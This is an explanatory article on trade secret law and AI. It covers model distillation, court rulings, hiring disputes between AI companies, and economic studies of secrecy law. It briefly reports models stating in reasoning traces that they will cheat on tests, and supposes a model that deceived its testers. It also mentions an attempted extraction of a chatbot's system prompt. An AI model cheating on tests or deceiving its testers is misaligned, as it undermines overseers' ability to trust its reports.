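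American companies also distil each other's models. Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Tishler notes that validation would be a plausible defence. A company that checks its model against a rival's sends large batches of structured questions and stores the answers, as a distiller does, so the plaintiff would have to prove that the answers were used in training. As of May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision on whether distillation is misappropriation.

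### Is the copied behaviour a secret?

A developer that sued over distillation would first have to identify the secret. Its weights qualify, but the distiller does not get them, and the distilled model resembles the original only in its behavior. Queries can occasionally reveal a small part of the weights. In 2024, researchers recovered one layer from each of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces.

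A January 2026 ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, makes it hard to claim software's behaviour as a trade secret. CLEAResult, which runs energy-efficiency programmes for utilities, had hired NEXT Payment Solutions to build a tool for booking appointments. Before CLEAResult switched to another program, its developers studied the tool's screens so that the replacement would do the same things. They never saw the source code. NEXT sued and listed 34 modules and five combinations of modules as its trade secrets, describing them in phrases such as "manages the inventory of appointments".

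Judge Maldonado (2026), in *NEXT Payment Solutions, Inc. v. CLEAResult Consulting, Inc.*, wrote that NEXT had described what its software did but not how. Anyone who used the tool could see what it did. CLEAResult's staff had signed non-disclosure agreements, but the court thought these affected only whether the staff could lawfully use what they saw, and could not make a visible function secret. NEXT also argued that the functions were "new and valuable", but this did not help its case. By the same reasoning, a model's skill at writing code is not a secret, however much the developer spent on it, because every customer can see it.

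The developer's best reply is that its secret lies deeper than the abilities users can see. Tishler quotes an analysis that describes the secret as the "aggregate of learned representations" inside the model, which the developer has chosen not to release. But courts require an owner to identify its secret concretely. The developer could point to the weights file, but the distiller never had it. It could instead point to the abilities the distiller copied, but customers can see those. It is hard to find a description that avoids both problems.

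According to a footnote in Maldonado, an owner need not always produce source code or algorithms. The footnote cites a 1990 case in which the court protected a package of generic programs because an expert testified that others could not readily duplicate the way the programs fitted together. A developer could try to offer similar testimony about its model's behaviour as a whole.

### Who has to prove it

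The developer would also have to prove that its secret was not readily ascertainable, at least under federal law. The Ninth Circuit held this in July 2026, in a case whose facts were much worse for the defendant than those of most distillation disputes. Three senior engineers had left Comet, which makes components for chip-making equipment, and joined its rival XP Power with thousands of confidential files. They delivered complete designs in nine days. XP's executives had a recording of a call in which one of the engineers, while still working for Comet, offered a "turnkey" design. A jury awarded Comet $40 million.

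The appeals court threw out the award and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury that XP must prove the secrets were readily ascertainable. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC*, Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote that the DTSA requires the owner to prove they were not. The test is what an expert could have learned by proper means, regardless of what XP actually did. XP's expert had testified that much of the information was in public patents or could be learned by opening competitors' products and measuring the parts. Comet's lawyers responded mostly by focusing on XP's misconduct. A developer could make the same mistake if it spent its trial on a defendant's fake accounts instead of proving that its secrets were not readily ascertainable.

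If a rival needed 16 million exchanges to distill a model, the developer can argue that the information was not easy to get. But the developer would still have to show that nobody could have obtained it more easily by lawful means, and that may get harder every year. Sprankling expects that courts will eventually decide whether information is readily ascertainable based on the abilities of AI systems, which can search and combine far more material than a person can.

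Damages would also be difficult to establish. Comet sought all the research costs XP avoided, and Hamilton objected that nobody had separated the costs of protected information from the costs of information XP could have found lawfully. A frontier developer would be tempted to claim the cost of a whole training run, even though much of that cost goes into methods that are already public.

California law is more favorable to owners on this point, because the defendant must prove that the information was readily ascertainable and must actually have obtained it from the accessible source. However, California requires an owner to identify its secrets before it can demand evidence from the other side, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2025 that the DTSA does not. Farella Braun + Martel's *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?* suggests that the 2025 ruling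 had made it attractive to bring only federal claims, and that *Comet* may change that. The *Comet* ruling may not be final, since Comet asked the Supreme Court in September for more time to seek review.

### Were the means improper?

The most helpful precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 decision by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Compulife kept a database of life insurance prices, and its website gave free quotes to anyone who asked. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. Each quote was public, but the court held that taking so many by machine might still be improper. It reasoned that Compulife had implicitly allowed people to take "as many quotes as is humanly possible", and a bot could take far more. The court compared the scraping to the aerial photography in the du Pont case. In 2024 it upheld a finding that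 the scraping was misappropriation.

Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation, but two differences give reason to doubt it. Compulife's secret was its database, and 43 million quotes were a large part of it, whereas 16 million answers are not part of a model's weights. Developers also sell bulk access through interfaces designed for other companies' programs, so they would struggle to argue that they permitted only as many questions as a human could type.

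False accounts are better evidence of improper means because the DTSA's definition covers misrepresentation. A developer could make that argument without relying on *Compulife*, but would still lose if what the distiller obtained was not a secret.

Juries may be more sympathetic to trade secret owners than the doctrine suggests. Camilla Hrdy's blog post *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025) describes a study she wrote with two co-authors, which suggests that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI to get the information.

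### Do terms of service change the answer?

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Tishler considers it unsettled whether breaking such a term turns reverse engineering into misappropriation. The DTSA treats breach of a duty to maintain secrecy as improper. This wording is awkward for developers because their terms restrict how customers use outputs but don't require them to keep outputs confidential, and customers publish outputs all the time. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal judge in California dismissed a trade secret claim against a company that had reverse engineered a rival's software in breach of the software's licence.

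The EU Trade Secrets Directive refers to such duties more directly. A contract can prohibit reverse engineering of a product that someone lawfully possesses, but apparently not of one on the public market. It is unclear which description fits a model that customers can only query.

Terms of service probably do more to show that the owner took reasonable measures. Hrdy writes that courts defer heavily to these terms, although she doubts that precautions are reasonable if a user can get the information through simple prompting. Weil's lawyers expect courts to look for technical safeguards as well, such as testing whether a model's instructions can be extracted, logging what users do and limiting who can sign up. They also worry about an arms race in which companies spend more on protection than the information is worth.

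A developer can sue for breach of contract without proving that it had a trade secret. But it may be impossible to find the people behind 24,000 false accounts, and someone who downloads a distilled model from the internet has no contract with the original developer. Trade secret law can hold such third parties liable if they had reason to know of the theft, but Tishler doubts that this rule suits a secret allegedly contained in publicly released weights.

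Computer-access law is another option. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity, an AI search company, to stop using agents to enter Amazon's systems. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing after Amazon told it to stop, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit has suspended the order during the appeal. If her reasoning is upheld, a developer could sue a distiller it had expressly banned without having to prove that any answer was secret.

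### OpenEvidence's three lawsuits

OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, raised most of these questions when it sued three competitors in 2025. None of the suits produced a decision on whether OpenEvidence had a trade secret.

In its complaint against Pathway Medical, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's co-founder had registered with an invalid American provider number and tried to trick OpenEvidence's chatbot into revealing its system prompt, which OpenEvidence regarded as one of its "crown jewels". A system prompt has a stronger claim to protection under the *NEXT* ruling than a model's behaviour does, because the prompt is part of how the product works. But text that a model freely outputs may not count as secret, a doubt that lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) also raised.

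Pathway Medical said in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the incident was a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot disclosed nothing. OpenEvidence had not shown its prompt to the court, even under seal, or alleged that Pathway obtained any of it. Pathway also accused OpenEvidence's engineering lead of posing as a doctor to use Pathway's product.

Doximity, another of the three competitors, then bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). Soon afterwards, OpenEvidence settled with the remaining competitor, Veracity Health. Against Doximity, it dropped its trade secret claim and relied on claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment (何, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*, 2026). A judge let those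 claims and Doximity's counterclaims proceed in January 2026, and the companies settled in October. Plaintiffs drop claims for many tactical reasons, so OpenEvidence's decision is only weak evidence that its trade secret claim would have failed.

### What developers hide from everyone

Since the courts might not stop distillation, developers have good reason to give distillers less to copy. The obvious thing to withhold is the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A rival with these traces can train its own model on the reasoning as well as the answers.

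When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning trace. It cited competitive advantage, user experience, and its wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained the model to make presentable. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Three months later it began summarising long traces in its next models, and customers who wanted the raw text had to contact its sales staff. Google replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries at about the same time, and programmers who had used the raw traces to find errors complained.

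Safety researchers also lose evidence, because a raw trace sometimes contains a plain statement that the model is about to cheat on a test, and a summary may leave that out. Outsiders who want complete traces can study models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's, but they can't be sure that their findings apply to the leading closed models.

Developers also restrict who can have an account. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to prove their identity before using some of its models through its API, and Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership. These restrictions make distillation harder but also exclude some legitimate researchers.

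Terms of service can also discourage safety testing, which can look a lot like extraction. A researcher may send thousands of strange questions or try to get around a model's safeguards, and the terms often forbid both reverse engineering and evading restrictions. In March 2024, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. They said fear of losing their accounts was discouraging research.

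Trade secret law explains only some of these restrictions:

| Restriction | Does trade secret protection depend on it? | Would a developer probably do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights on its own servers | Yes, for the weights | Yes, unless it wants to release an open model |
| Hiding reasoning traces | Only for a claim to the traces themselves | Yes, to slow down distillation |
| Checking identities and blocking regions | No, but it helps to show reasonable measures | Yes, to stop distillation and other misuse |
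| Forbidding customers to train competing models | Probably not | Yes, to have a contract claim |
| Forbidding all reverse engineering, including safety research | Partly, since some limit on extraction helps | Less clear, since a narrower ban would stop most rivals |

The history of reasoning traces supports this reading. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI hid its traces while Anthropic showed them, although the same trade secret law applied to both. The distinction in the *NEXT* case adds a small legal reason to hide traces, because a trace that every customer can read is part of what the product visibly does. But a developer that shows a trace gives up secrecy only in what the trace reveals, and keeps its rights in the weights and any parts of the training recipe that the trace does not disclose.

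Lemley's theory predicts that developers would hide less if the law protected them better. That is plausible for distillation by American rivals, whom a court can order to stop. It is much less likely for the three companies Anthropic named, which are in China and may ignore an American judgment. Developers would probably keep summarising traces as long as they worried about those companies.

The broad bans on research would be easier to change. A developer could allow good-faith safety testing in its terms while forbidding anyone to train a competing model on the results. If it worried that a tester might uncover a real secret, such as part of the weights, it could require testers to keep that information alone confidential. The developer would lose little or no trade secret protection. Researchers would still have to negotiate access to the raw traces and the weights.

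## Hiring researchers who know a rival's secrets

A company that can't learn enough by querying a rival's model can try to hire the people who trained it. California, where most leading American developers are headquartered, does very little to stop those people from leaving. But the law bars them from using their old employer's trade secrets in the new job, so someone has to distinguish those secrets from ordinary skill.

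### General skill and secrets

Employees may take their general skill, knowledge and experience to a new job, even if they gained them at the old employer's expense. The EU Trade Secrets Directive has a similar rule for experience and skills that employees honestly acquired in the normal course of their work. To tell skill from secrets, American judges ask how widely people in the field know the information, how specific it is to the old employer's business, and whether the employee could still work in the field without it. Here is how that might apply to someone who trains frontier models:

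| What the researcher knows | Probable status |
|---|---|
| How to work out why a large training run has become unstable | General skill |
| A technique from a published paper that she first used at work | Public knowledge |
| The exact mix of data behind an unreleased model | Trade secret, even if she has it only in her memory |
| That a certain way of rewarding the model failed in three expensive runs | Possibly a trade secret, but hard to separate from her judgement |

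The failed runs are the hardest case. Suppose a new colleague proposes the same reward method and the researcher says she doubts it will work. Her remark could save the new employer millions of dollars, and she may not know whether her doubt comes from the failed runs or from ten years of training models. If the failed runs produced a model that deceived its testers, she also has a good safety reason to speak up. But warning her colleague would reveal something about how her old employer trains its models, so a cautious lawyer might tell her to keep quiet.

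### Non-competes and inevitable disclosure

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving, so the old employer can block the move without proving which ideas were secret. California has refused to enforce these agreements since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. A statute in effect since 2024 makes them unenforceable in California wherever the employee signed them.

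Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also ban non-competes, but most states enforce them if their length and scope are reasonable. Some states protect only lower-paid workers, which doesn't help frontier researchers. A 2025 Florida law allows non-competes of up to four years for well-paid staff. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas blocked it before it took effect, and the agency later dropped its appeal. British courts enforce reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. Much of what a researcher knew about her old employer's training recipe would be out of date after a year.

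In some states, an employer without a non-compete can get a similar result through the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. Under it, a court can bar a person from a new job because the work would necessarily draw on a former employer's secrets. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew its plans for sports drinks, accepted a job at Quaker, which owned Gatorade. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months, partly because he had not been candid with PepsiCo about leaving.

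A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in 2002, in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, because it would impose a non-compete that the employee had never agreed to. Under the DTSA, judges also cannot stop someone from taking a job. They may put conditions on the job, but only based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just on what the person knows. A trade secret owner in a state that accepts the doctrine can still rely on state law.

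### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a senior engineer on its Grok chatbot, alleging that he copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Li denies wrongdoing. In September, xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, accusing it of recruiting Li and other employees to get xAI's secrets. The others included an engineer who had allegedly copied source code and a finance executive who knew how xAI built data centres so quickly.

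Before the first hearing, Judge Rita Lin told the parties that xAI had too few facts to support a claim that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). She dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, but let xAI try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI identified no misconduct by OpenAI, only "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time".

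xAI's amended complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI wanted secrets about Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other late-stage training techniques that Li understood. Lin dismissed this version on June 15, and this time xAI could not amend it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she considered it routine to ask candidates about their previous work, and did not think one could infer from this that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. Otherwise employers might face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

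Lin also found that xAI had not shown that the presentation contained its secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported. She found that xAI had also not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew it might contain them. At most, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the DTSA. One drawback of this reasoning is that an interviewer who asks whether a slide is confidential may increase the company's risk of liability, which depends on what the company knew or had reason to know.

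Lin did not decide whether OpenAI had used anything that belonged to xAI. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls proof of use one of the hardest questions in such cases. A stolen training technique might leave no recognisable trace in the finished weights. The best evidence would be in the rival's code and internal messages, which the owner usually can't demand until it has alleged enough facts to avoid dismissal. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence about what, if anything, reached OpenAI.

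xAI gave notice of appeal on July 13. Hours later, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal expenses, arguing that the case "should never have been filed", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. The DTSA allows such an award if the owner sued in bad faith, which is harder to establish than that the suit failed.

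The rulings in OpenAI's favour did not end xAI's separate case against Li. In September 2025, Lin had issued a temporary order in that case. According to press reports, it barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its files. OpenAI says Li never worked there.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, over consumer hardware rather than AI models, but the case raises the same questions about hiring. Apple's allegations about OpenAI's own conduct are much more specific than xAI's were, and many are based on messages that departing employees left on Apple laptops.

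Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) names two former employees. Apple alleges that Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, kept an Apple laptop when he left for OpenAI in January, found that a bug still let him into Apple's network storage, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working on OpenAI's hardware. Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, allegedly used Apple's code names to question candidates about unreleased products and told candidates to bring Apple parts to their interviews for "show and tell". Apple also accuses OpenAI of sharing an internal Apple document on exit procedures with recruits before they gave notice. According to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*, Apple later said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information.

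OpenAI denies wanting or having Apple's secrets. Its *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) includes texts in which Liu's former colleagues asked him for technical details and help finding files weeks after he had left. OpenAI also said that Apple often fails to cut off former employees' access, and that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, but Apple cannot win its trade secret suit on that fact alone. Lemley, who proposed the theory that trade secret law reduces secrecy, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is legal in California. He added that OpenAI would have a problem if those employees had taken documents that OpenAI was using.

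On October 13, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over its guides for interviewing Apple candidates and copies of device contents that it had already collected. He also allowed Apple to question Liu, Tan and a third former Apple employee under oath. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that he refused a faster search of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He also put off every request that used Apple's term "Apple Originated Information", which he called "amorphous". Apple's expert concluded that Liu used a trade secret file in March, while the defendants' expert found no evidence that Liu had used one with any AI platform.

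At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using the disputed information, but he called Apple's proposed inspection of devices and file stores a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending. OpenAI had just accused a former employee, who had returned to Apple, of sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence of this. Levytam reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026) that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination. By October 28, Davila had ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge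 grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

### What a hiring company can do

Companies usually start by having the recruit sign an offer letter that tells them not to bring or use anything confidential. This costs almost nothing and helps the company argue later that it did not encourage a theft. It does much less to keep secrets out if interviewers ask for them anyway. Apple alleges that OpenAI required candidates to prepare slides for a "Technical Deep Dive" on their recent work. Such slides would be hard to make impressive without confidential detail. OpenAI has cited its interview guide in its defence, according to Cult of Mac, but a guide works only if interviewers follow it. A former colleague of the candidate is a particularly risky interviewer because they know which questions to ask.

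The company next asks the recruit to return the old employer's equipment and confirm that no work files remain on personal phones or cloud accounts. People forget about automatic backups, and Liu's alleged access came through a fault in Apple's own system. Recruits who find old files should not quietly delete them, since that can look like destroying evidence. The new employer should not read them either, so it is safest for an outside specialist or lawyer to arrange their return.

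Even if a company's check finds that a recruit has a rival's files, the company may still be sued. In 2016, Uber completed its purchase of the self-driving truck start-up Otto even though investigators had found that Otto's co-founder, Anthony Levandowski, still had files from Google, his former employer. Google's sister company Waymo sued and obtained the investigators' report, and in 2018 Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million.

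Separation is the most expensive precaution. The company keeps the recruit off projects that overlap with the old job for, say, six months, and keeps dated records showing that other people developed the overlapping work. A frontier developer probably hired the researcher to work on the same problem, so separation wastes much of what it is paying for. Separation also fails if she tells colleagues something useful from her old job in casual conversation, which the records wouldn't show.

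A complaint from the old employer makes all of this more urgent, because it may give the new employer reason to know about a theft. The emails that OpenAI published show how easily such a warning can go unresolved. In February, Apple's lawyer wrote to OpenAI's general counsel about former employees keeping confidential information, then mistakenly thanked him for a phone call the lawyer had actually had with one of those employees. OpenAI's counsel asked Apple whether the lawyer represented it, and Apple confirmed that he did. OpenAI says it heard nothing more for five months, until Apple sued.

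### Whether the suits deter people from moving

Lin's rulings are good evidence that courts in California protect job mobility. She rejected xAI's case twice at the first stage, and her reasoning applies to any company that asks ordinary interview questions. Apple's early success is consistent with this because its strongest allegations concern taking files and parts, which no mobility rule protects.

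But a suit can deter people even if it fails. More than $1 million in legal expenses is a small sum for OpenAI, but it could seriously hurt a start-up with ten employees. An individual engineer has even more to fear, including legal bills, a search of personal devices and a public accusation of theft. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers see these suits as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees. Lawyers who bring such suits have an interest in calling them powerful, so their view is weak evidence that the suits work.

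Both readings are probably right, one for the hiring company and the other for the engineer. The dismissals mostly protect the company, while the engineer can still face a separate suit, as Li does. I also expect the suits to change what people say before they change where they work. Liu's former colleagues kept texting him for six weeks after he left, until one of them called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread. Researchers at different developers who have read about these cases may well stop having such conversations, including those about a training method that made a model unsafe.

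There is little direct evidence of this so far. Economists have measured how non-competes and the inevitable disclosure doctrine affect job moves in other industries, but the AI suits are too recent for a similar comparison. One could check whether moves from xAI to OpenAI fell after September 2025 relative to moves between other developers, but xAI's other troubles would make the result hard to interpret. Changes in what researchers tell each other would be even harder to measure.

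## What studies find about secrecy law and the spread of knowledge

Economists have little data on AI researchers, but they have studied secrecy law in other industries for decades. Most of the evidence suggests that when the law protects secrets more strongly, some companies spend a little more on research and other companies learn less from it. Economists call this learning a knowledge spillover, a benefit that others get from a firm's research without paying for it. The effects probably run in the same direction in frontier AI, but their sizes probably differ, because the studies cover industries where knowledge spread over years and companies patented much of what they found.

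### How to isolate the effect of a law

American states changed their secrecy laws at different dates, so researchers can estimate a law's effect by comparing the change in a state that adopted it with the change over the same period in similar states that didn't. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose that 10 of every 100 inventors in a state changed employers each year before a new law and 11 did afterwards, while the rate in similar states without the law rose from 10 to 13. The estimate is that the law prevented two moves per 100 inventors each year. Comparing only California with Massachusetts would reveal little about the law, because the two states also differ in their universities, investors and industries. Comparing only one state before and after a new law isn't much better, because the economy changes too.

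This comparison gives the right answer only if the two groups of states would have followed the same path had the law not changed. Researchers can check whether the groups followed the same path before the change, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it. The method also works badly if a state changed its law because of the trend under study, as when local companies were losing staff and lobbied for help. Accidental changes in the law are especially useful because they avoid this problem.

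Researchers also need observable evidence of knowledge that companies want to hide. Most count patents, and treat a later patent's citation of an earlier one as a sign that one inventor built on another's work. Patent data are especially hard to interpret in studies of secrecy law, because a company that can rely on secrecy has less need for patents. A fall in patents may mean that the company invented less, or only that it hid more.

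### Job moves and regional growth

The modern debate began with *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson 1999), which compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology cluster around Boston. Gilson argued that the job-hopping culture other scholars had credited for Silicon Valley's success was a result of California's refusal to enforce non-competes, which let engineers take what they knew to other employers and start-ups. The argument is plausible, but a comparison of two places cannot rule out the many other differences between them as explanations.

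In a 2006 paper, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested whether computer workers change employers more often in Silicon Valley, using monthly survey data from the 20 largest metropolitan areas. Computer workers there changed employers about 40% more often than the sample average. Other computer clusters in California had similar rates, which suggests a statewide cause such as California's refusal to enforce noncompete agreements. But workers in other Californian industries did not change employers unusually often, although the same law covered them. The economists wrote that they had no direct evidence that the law was responsible and could not rule out local culture.

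Better evidence came from an apparent mistake by the Michigan legislature. Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, but in March 1985 it repealed several old antitrust statutes, including the one that contained the ban. A local employment lawyer later recalled, "We backed our way into it," and more than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mention non-competes.

In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) followed 98,468 inventors who had patented in Michigan, or in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes, before Michigan repealed its ban on enforcing them. They counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. After the repeal, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to move, relative to inventors in the other states. The drop was larger for inventors who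 worked in a narrow technical field and for those who built mostly on their own employer's patents. A specialist in training very large models would fit both descriptions.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Non-compete Agreements*, a later review by Marx and Fleming, puts the overall drop at 8.1%. Patent records also show a move only if the inventor patents at both companies, and the average inventor in the sample had fewer than four patents over a career. Michigan's raw rate of job changes levelled off after 1985 rather than falling, while the rate in the other states kept rising, so the result depends heavily on whether those states are a fair comparison.

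A law can affect people who never go to court. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition, and a quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the field, though none of them had been sued. Some interviewees avoided telling former colleagues where they worked, and one lost touch with much of the field because people quit without saying where they were going. Fear of a trade secret suit could make AI researchers similarly guarded, even in California, which bans most non-competes.

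Michigan also seems to have lost talent. Marx and Fleming report that inventors left for states that did not enforce non-competes, and that the most productive inventors were the most likely to go. The pattern remains when they exclude moves to California. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical workers who stayed in Michigan became more likely to switch industries, earned less when they did, and moved less often into new types of jobs. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied changes to non-compete law across all states between 1991 and 2014, and estimated that a typical increase in enforceability led to 16–19% fewer patents over the following ten years.

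These results concern non-competes, which most frontier developers in California cannot use. They are still relevant to trade secret law because they show how much a legal barrier to changing jobs can matter. They also suggest that a state would slow the spread of training methods if it let AI companies enforce non-competes.

### Research spending and patents under stronger statutes

The states' gradual adoption of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA) from about 1980 provides a more direct test. The economist Ivan Png scored each state's law from 0 to 1 on six points, such as whether merely acquiring a secret counts as misappropriation and how long an owner has to sue. California's score rose from 0.22 to 0.47 when it adopted the Act in 1985.

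*Law and Innovation* (Png, 2017) examined the research spending of American companies between 1979 and 1998. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act was associated with 3.2% more spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1% more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. Makers of soap and of industrial machinery showed no significant change. This is the best evidence for the traditional defence of trade secret law, which is that companies do more research if they can keep the results to themselves. The increases are small, though, and more spending does not necessarily produce more discoveries. Growing local research may also have been part of the reason states adopted the Act when they did.

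Png addressed that last problem in a companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents*. The paper used three unrelated uniform laws to predict when each state would adopt the UTSA, because states that quickly adopt one uniform law tend to adopt others. This should separate the effect of the UTSA from local reasons for wanting it, as long as the unrelated laws did not affect patents. The UTSA was associated with 38.6% fewer patents after one year and with smaller drops later.

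According to Png, companies patent fewer of the technologies behind each product because secrecy now protects them better. But better protection also makes more products worth selling, and each new product brings some patents. Companies can change their filing habits faster than they can launch products, so patents fall sharply at first and then partly recover. Research spending held steady or rose, so the drop in patents is far too large to come mainly from a drop in invention. Most of it probably reflects information that companies stopped publishing.

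The drop was also larger among companies that spent more on research and among those in places where non-competes were more weakly enforced. Frontier developers in California fit both descriptions. One likely reason enforcement matters is that companies that can't stop their staff from leaving have more use for a law that covers what those staff take with them.

A manufacturing process is easier to keep secret than a product, which any buyer can examine. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that stronger protection under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA) disproportionately reduced patents on processes. Their simulations suggest that the lost disclosure could greatly harm later inventors, but that conclusion depends on their model of how inventors build on each other's work. Training methods are processes and are hardly visible in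 the finished model, so this result suggests companies would hide them.

All of this concerns what companies publish. Wang (2023), in *Trade Secrets Laws and Technology Spillovers*, tried to measure what their competitors learned, using a sample of listed American companies between 1980 and 2015. For each company, Wang added up the research spending of its technological neighbours, meaning other companies that patented in similar fields, and split the total by whether those neighbours were in states with the UTSA. A company usually patents more when its neighbours do more research, but this relationship was 27% weaker for neighbours in UTSA states. The link between neighbours' research and the company's own research spending was 51% weaker. Companies whose neighbours were in those states also hired fewer inventors from elsewhere.

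The main weakness is that Wang infers learning from numbers that rise together. Two chip companies might both do more research because demand for chips is growing, without learning from each other. Nearly every state had adopted the Act by the end of the period, so the later comparisons rely on few states. The wide gap between 27% and 51% is another reason to treat the result as a rough guide.

### Inventors under inevitable disclosure

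Some state courts have gone further and accepted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which can keep people out of new jobs even without a non-compete. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, studied 353,889 inventors between 1976 and 2003. They measured each inventor's output by their patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. After a state's courts accepted the doctrine, this output fell by 4–6% over the next two to four years. At five years the estimate was no longer statistically significant, partly because fewer inventors remained in the data. Rulings against the doctrine had no detectable effect on inventors, which makes sense because those rulings mostly left the law as it was.

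In Illinois, where the PepsiCo case made the doctrine famous in 1995, the estimated drop was 7% relative to inventors in seven other Midwestern states. The result also held with California excluded.

Comparing whole states instead of individual inventors gives a much larger estimated drop, of about 25%. That figure deserves little weight because states whose courts rejected the doctrine show an estimated drop of about the same size, even though the rejection changed nothing. Something else about the states probably explains much of both estimates.

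The researchers also asked why inventors did worse, and their results fit best with a loss of motivation. An inventor who can't easily take a better job has less reason to build a reputation that other employers can see. The data did not support another explanation, that ideas mixed less because fewer people changed jobs. Some companies probably switched from patents to secrecy, but the drop also appeared in a group of inventions for which that switch was unlikely. If lost motivation is the cause, secrecy law can reduce research inside the company it is meant to protect.

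The evidence on the doctrine is more mixed than any one paper suggests. *Secrecy and Patents* notes that other researchers have linked the doctrine to either more or fewer patents, depending on the sample and how they coded the rulings.

### What companies tell investors

Listed companies must tell investors a good deal about their business but have some choice about the details. Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, identified companies that relied on trade secrets from their annual reports and later lawsuits, and also used states' adoption of the UTSA. Companies that began to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information but voluntarily disclosed more information of other kinds.

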